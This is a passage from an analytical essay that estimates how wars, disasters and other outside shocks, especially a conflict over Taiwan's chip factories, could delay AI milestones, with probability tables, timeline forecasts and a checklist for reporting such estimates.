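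TSMC and its rivals are building advanced factories outside Taiwan, which should reduce the damage from a war there. Suppose Taiwan's share of advanced chip supply fell from 62% to an illustrative 40%. Losing all of Taiwan's output for a year would then delay AI progress by 3.4 months instead of 5.8, using the earlier conversion from lost chips to delay. But the move isn't finished, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* describes American leadership in AI as still dependent on Taiwan's supply chain.

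Moving the factories could also change the likelihood of war. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) asks whether bottlenecks in supply chains deter war, and suggests that the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips might do more to prevent a war over Taiwan than aircraft carriers. If dependence on Taiwan deters an attack, reducing it might make one more likely. In the example above, doubling the yearly chance of war would more than cancel the benefit of moving the factories, raising the average delay by about a sixth. Nobody has measured this effect reliably, so an analyst should vary the rate and the severity together as well as separately.

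Progress in AI may itself raise the risk of war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a country might attack if it expected a rival's AGI to destroy its exports and military position. They leaned towards about a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war, two risks that overlap. For a world on track to transformative AGI, they raised the chance of any severe war to 40%, and acknowledged that the size of this increase was a judgement. If their argument is right, the years just before a major AI milestone could be the most dangerous, and one year at an annual rate of 8% carries the same risk as four years at 2%.

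Other observers think the danger of war is exaggerated. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that the common idea that China will invade in 2027 causes needless panic and distorts priorities. This supports a lower estimated rate of war over the next year or two, but is less relevant to the following decade.

### How the forecast date changes the exposure

The sooner an AI milestone arrives, the less time there is for a shock to come first. The table keeps the rate at 2% a year.

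| Years until the milestone | Any shock first | Over a year's delay, a = 0.5 | Over a year's delay, a = 1 | Over a year's delay, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% | 5.4% | 1.1% |

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast mainly because of an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR, which implied that AI was already speeding up progress at one leading company to 1.7 times its historical rate.

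The forecast's individual methods gave median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, about three to 20 months after the forecast was made. The chance that a shock comes before the milestone is then about 0.5% to 3%. Leaving out shocks therefore makes little difference to the central forecast for this milestone, much less than the choice of method does.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to assume substantially lower chances of derailment. If their three shocks had a constant combined rate, the 40% chance over 20 years would become 12% over five years and 2.5% over one.

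Someone with a slower forecast, however, has good reason to include shocks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2047, assuming it happens this century. This is a broader milestone than an AI researcher, so the two dates aren't directly comparable. Over the intervening 20 years, the chance of at least one shock is 33%, and the chance of losing more than a year to one is between 1% and 10%.

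Recent forecasting errors are a reason to be cautious about the slow dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. These errors all suggest less time exposed to shocks, though 18 months of results don't show how wrong a 20-year forecast is.

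Forecast dates can also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. At a 2% annual rate of shocks, this reduced the chance of a shock before automated coding from about 7% to about 4%, without any new evidence about wars or disasters. An estimate of shock risk should therefore include the date of the AI forecast it depends on.

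Using only the median date can seriously understate the risk that a shock comes before a milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the milestone is one year away and a 40% chance that it is 20 years away. The median is one year, and the chance of a shock in that time is 2%. Over 20 years the chance is 33%, so the correct estimate is the weighted average, 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 33% = 14%, almost all of which comes from the 20-year case.

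The delay may also be smaller if the shock comes shortly before the milestone. In the earlier example, losing 60% of a year's new chips caused a delay of 5.6 months. But if the milestone needed only one more month of normal growth in compute, it would arrive about 1.3 months late, because most of the necessary chips would already be in use. The worked example ignores this effect, so it overstates the risk for milestones that are very close.

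A deliberate slowdown would instead increase exposure to outside shocks. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If an agreement postponed a milestone by five years, the chance of at least one outside shock in those extra years would be 10% at the 2% annual rate. This is a weak argument against a pause, since a pause is meant to gain time and a shock would add more. But it means the delay from a slowdown and the delay from shocks can't be estimated separately and then added.

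### A reporting checklist

A published estimate should include enough information for a reader to repeat it with different inputs. The right-hand column lists the choices made in the worked example.

| Item to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Unit of loss | Months by which the world reaches a given level of AI capability later than it otherwise would have |
| Event definition | A war, disaster, crash or other event from outside the AI industry; deliberate slowdowns excluded |
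| Threshold | A delay of at least two months |
| Upper limit | 60 months with a hard cut-off; 180 months as a check |
| Source of the rate | An illustrative 2% a year, varied from 1% to 8% |
| Horizon, and the AI forecast behind it | Ten years, with one, two and 20 years for comparison |
| Results under at least three tails | Ten-year chance of losing more than a year: 5.4% (a = 0.5), 2.7% (a = 1) and 0.5% (a = 2) |
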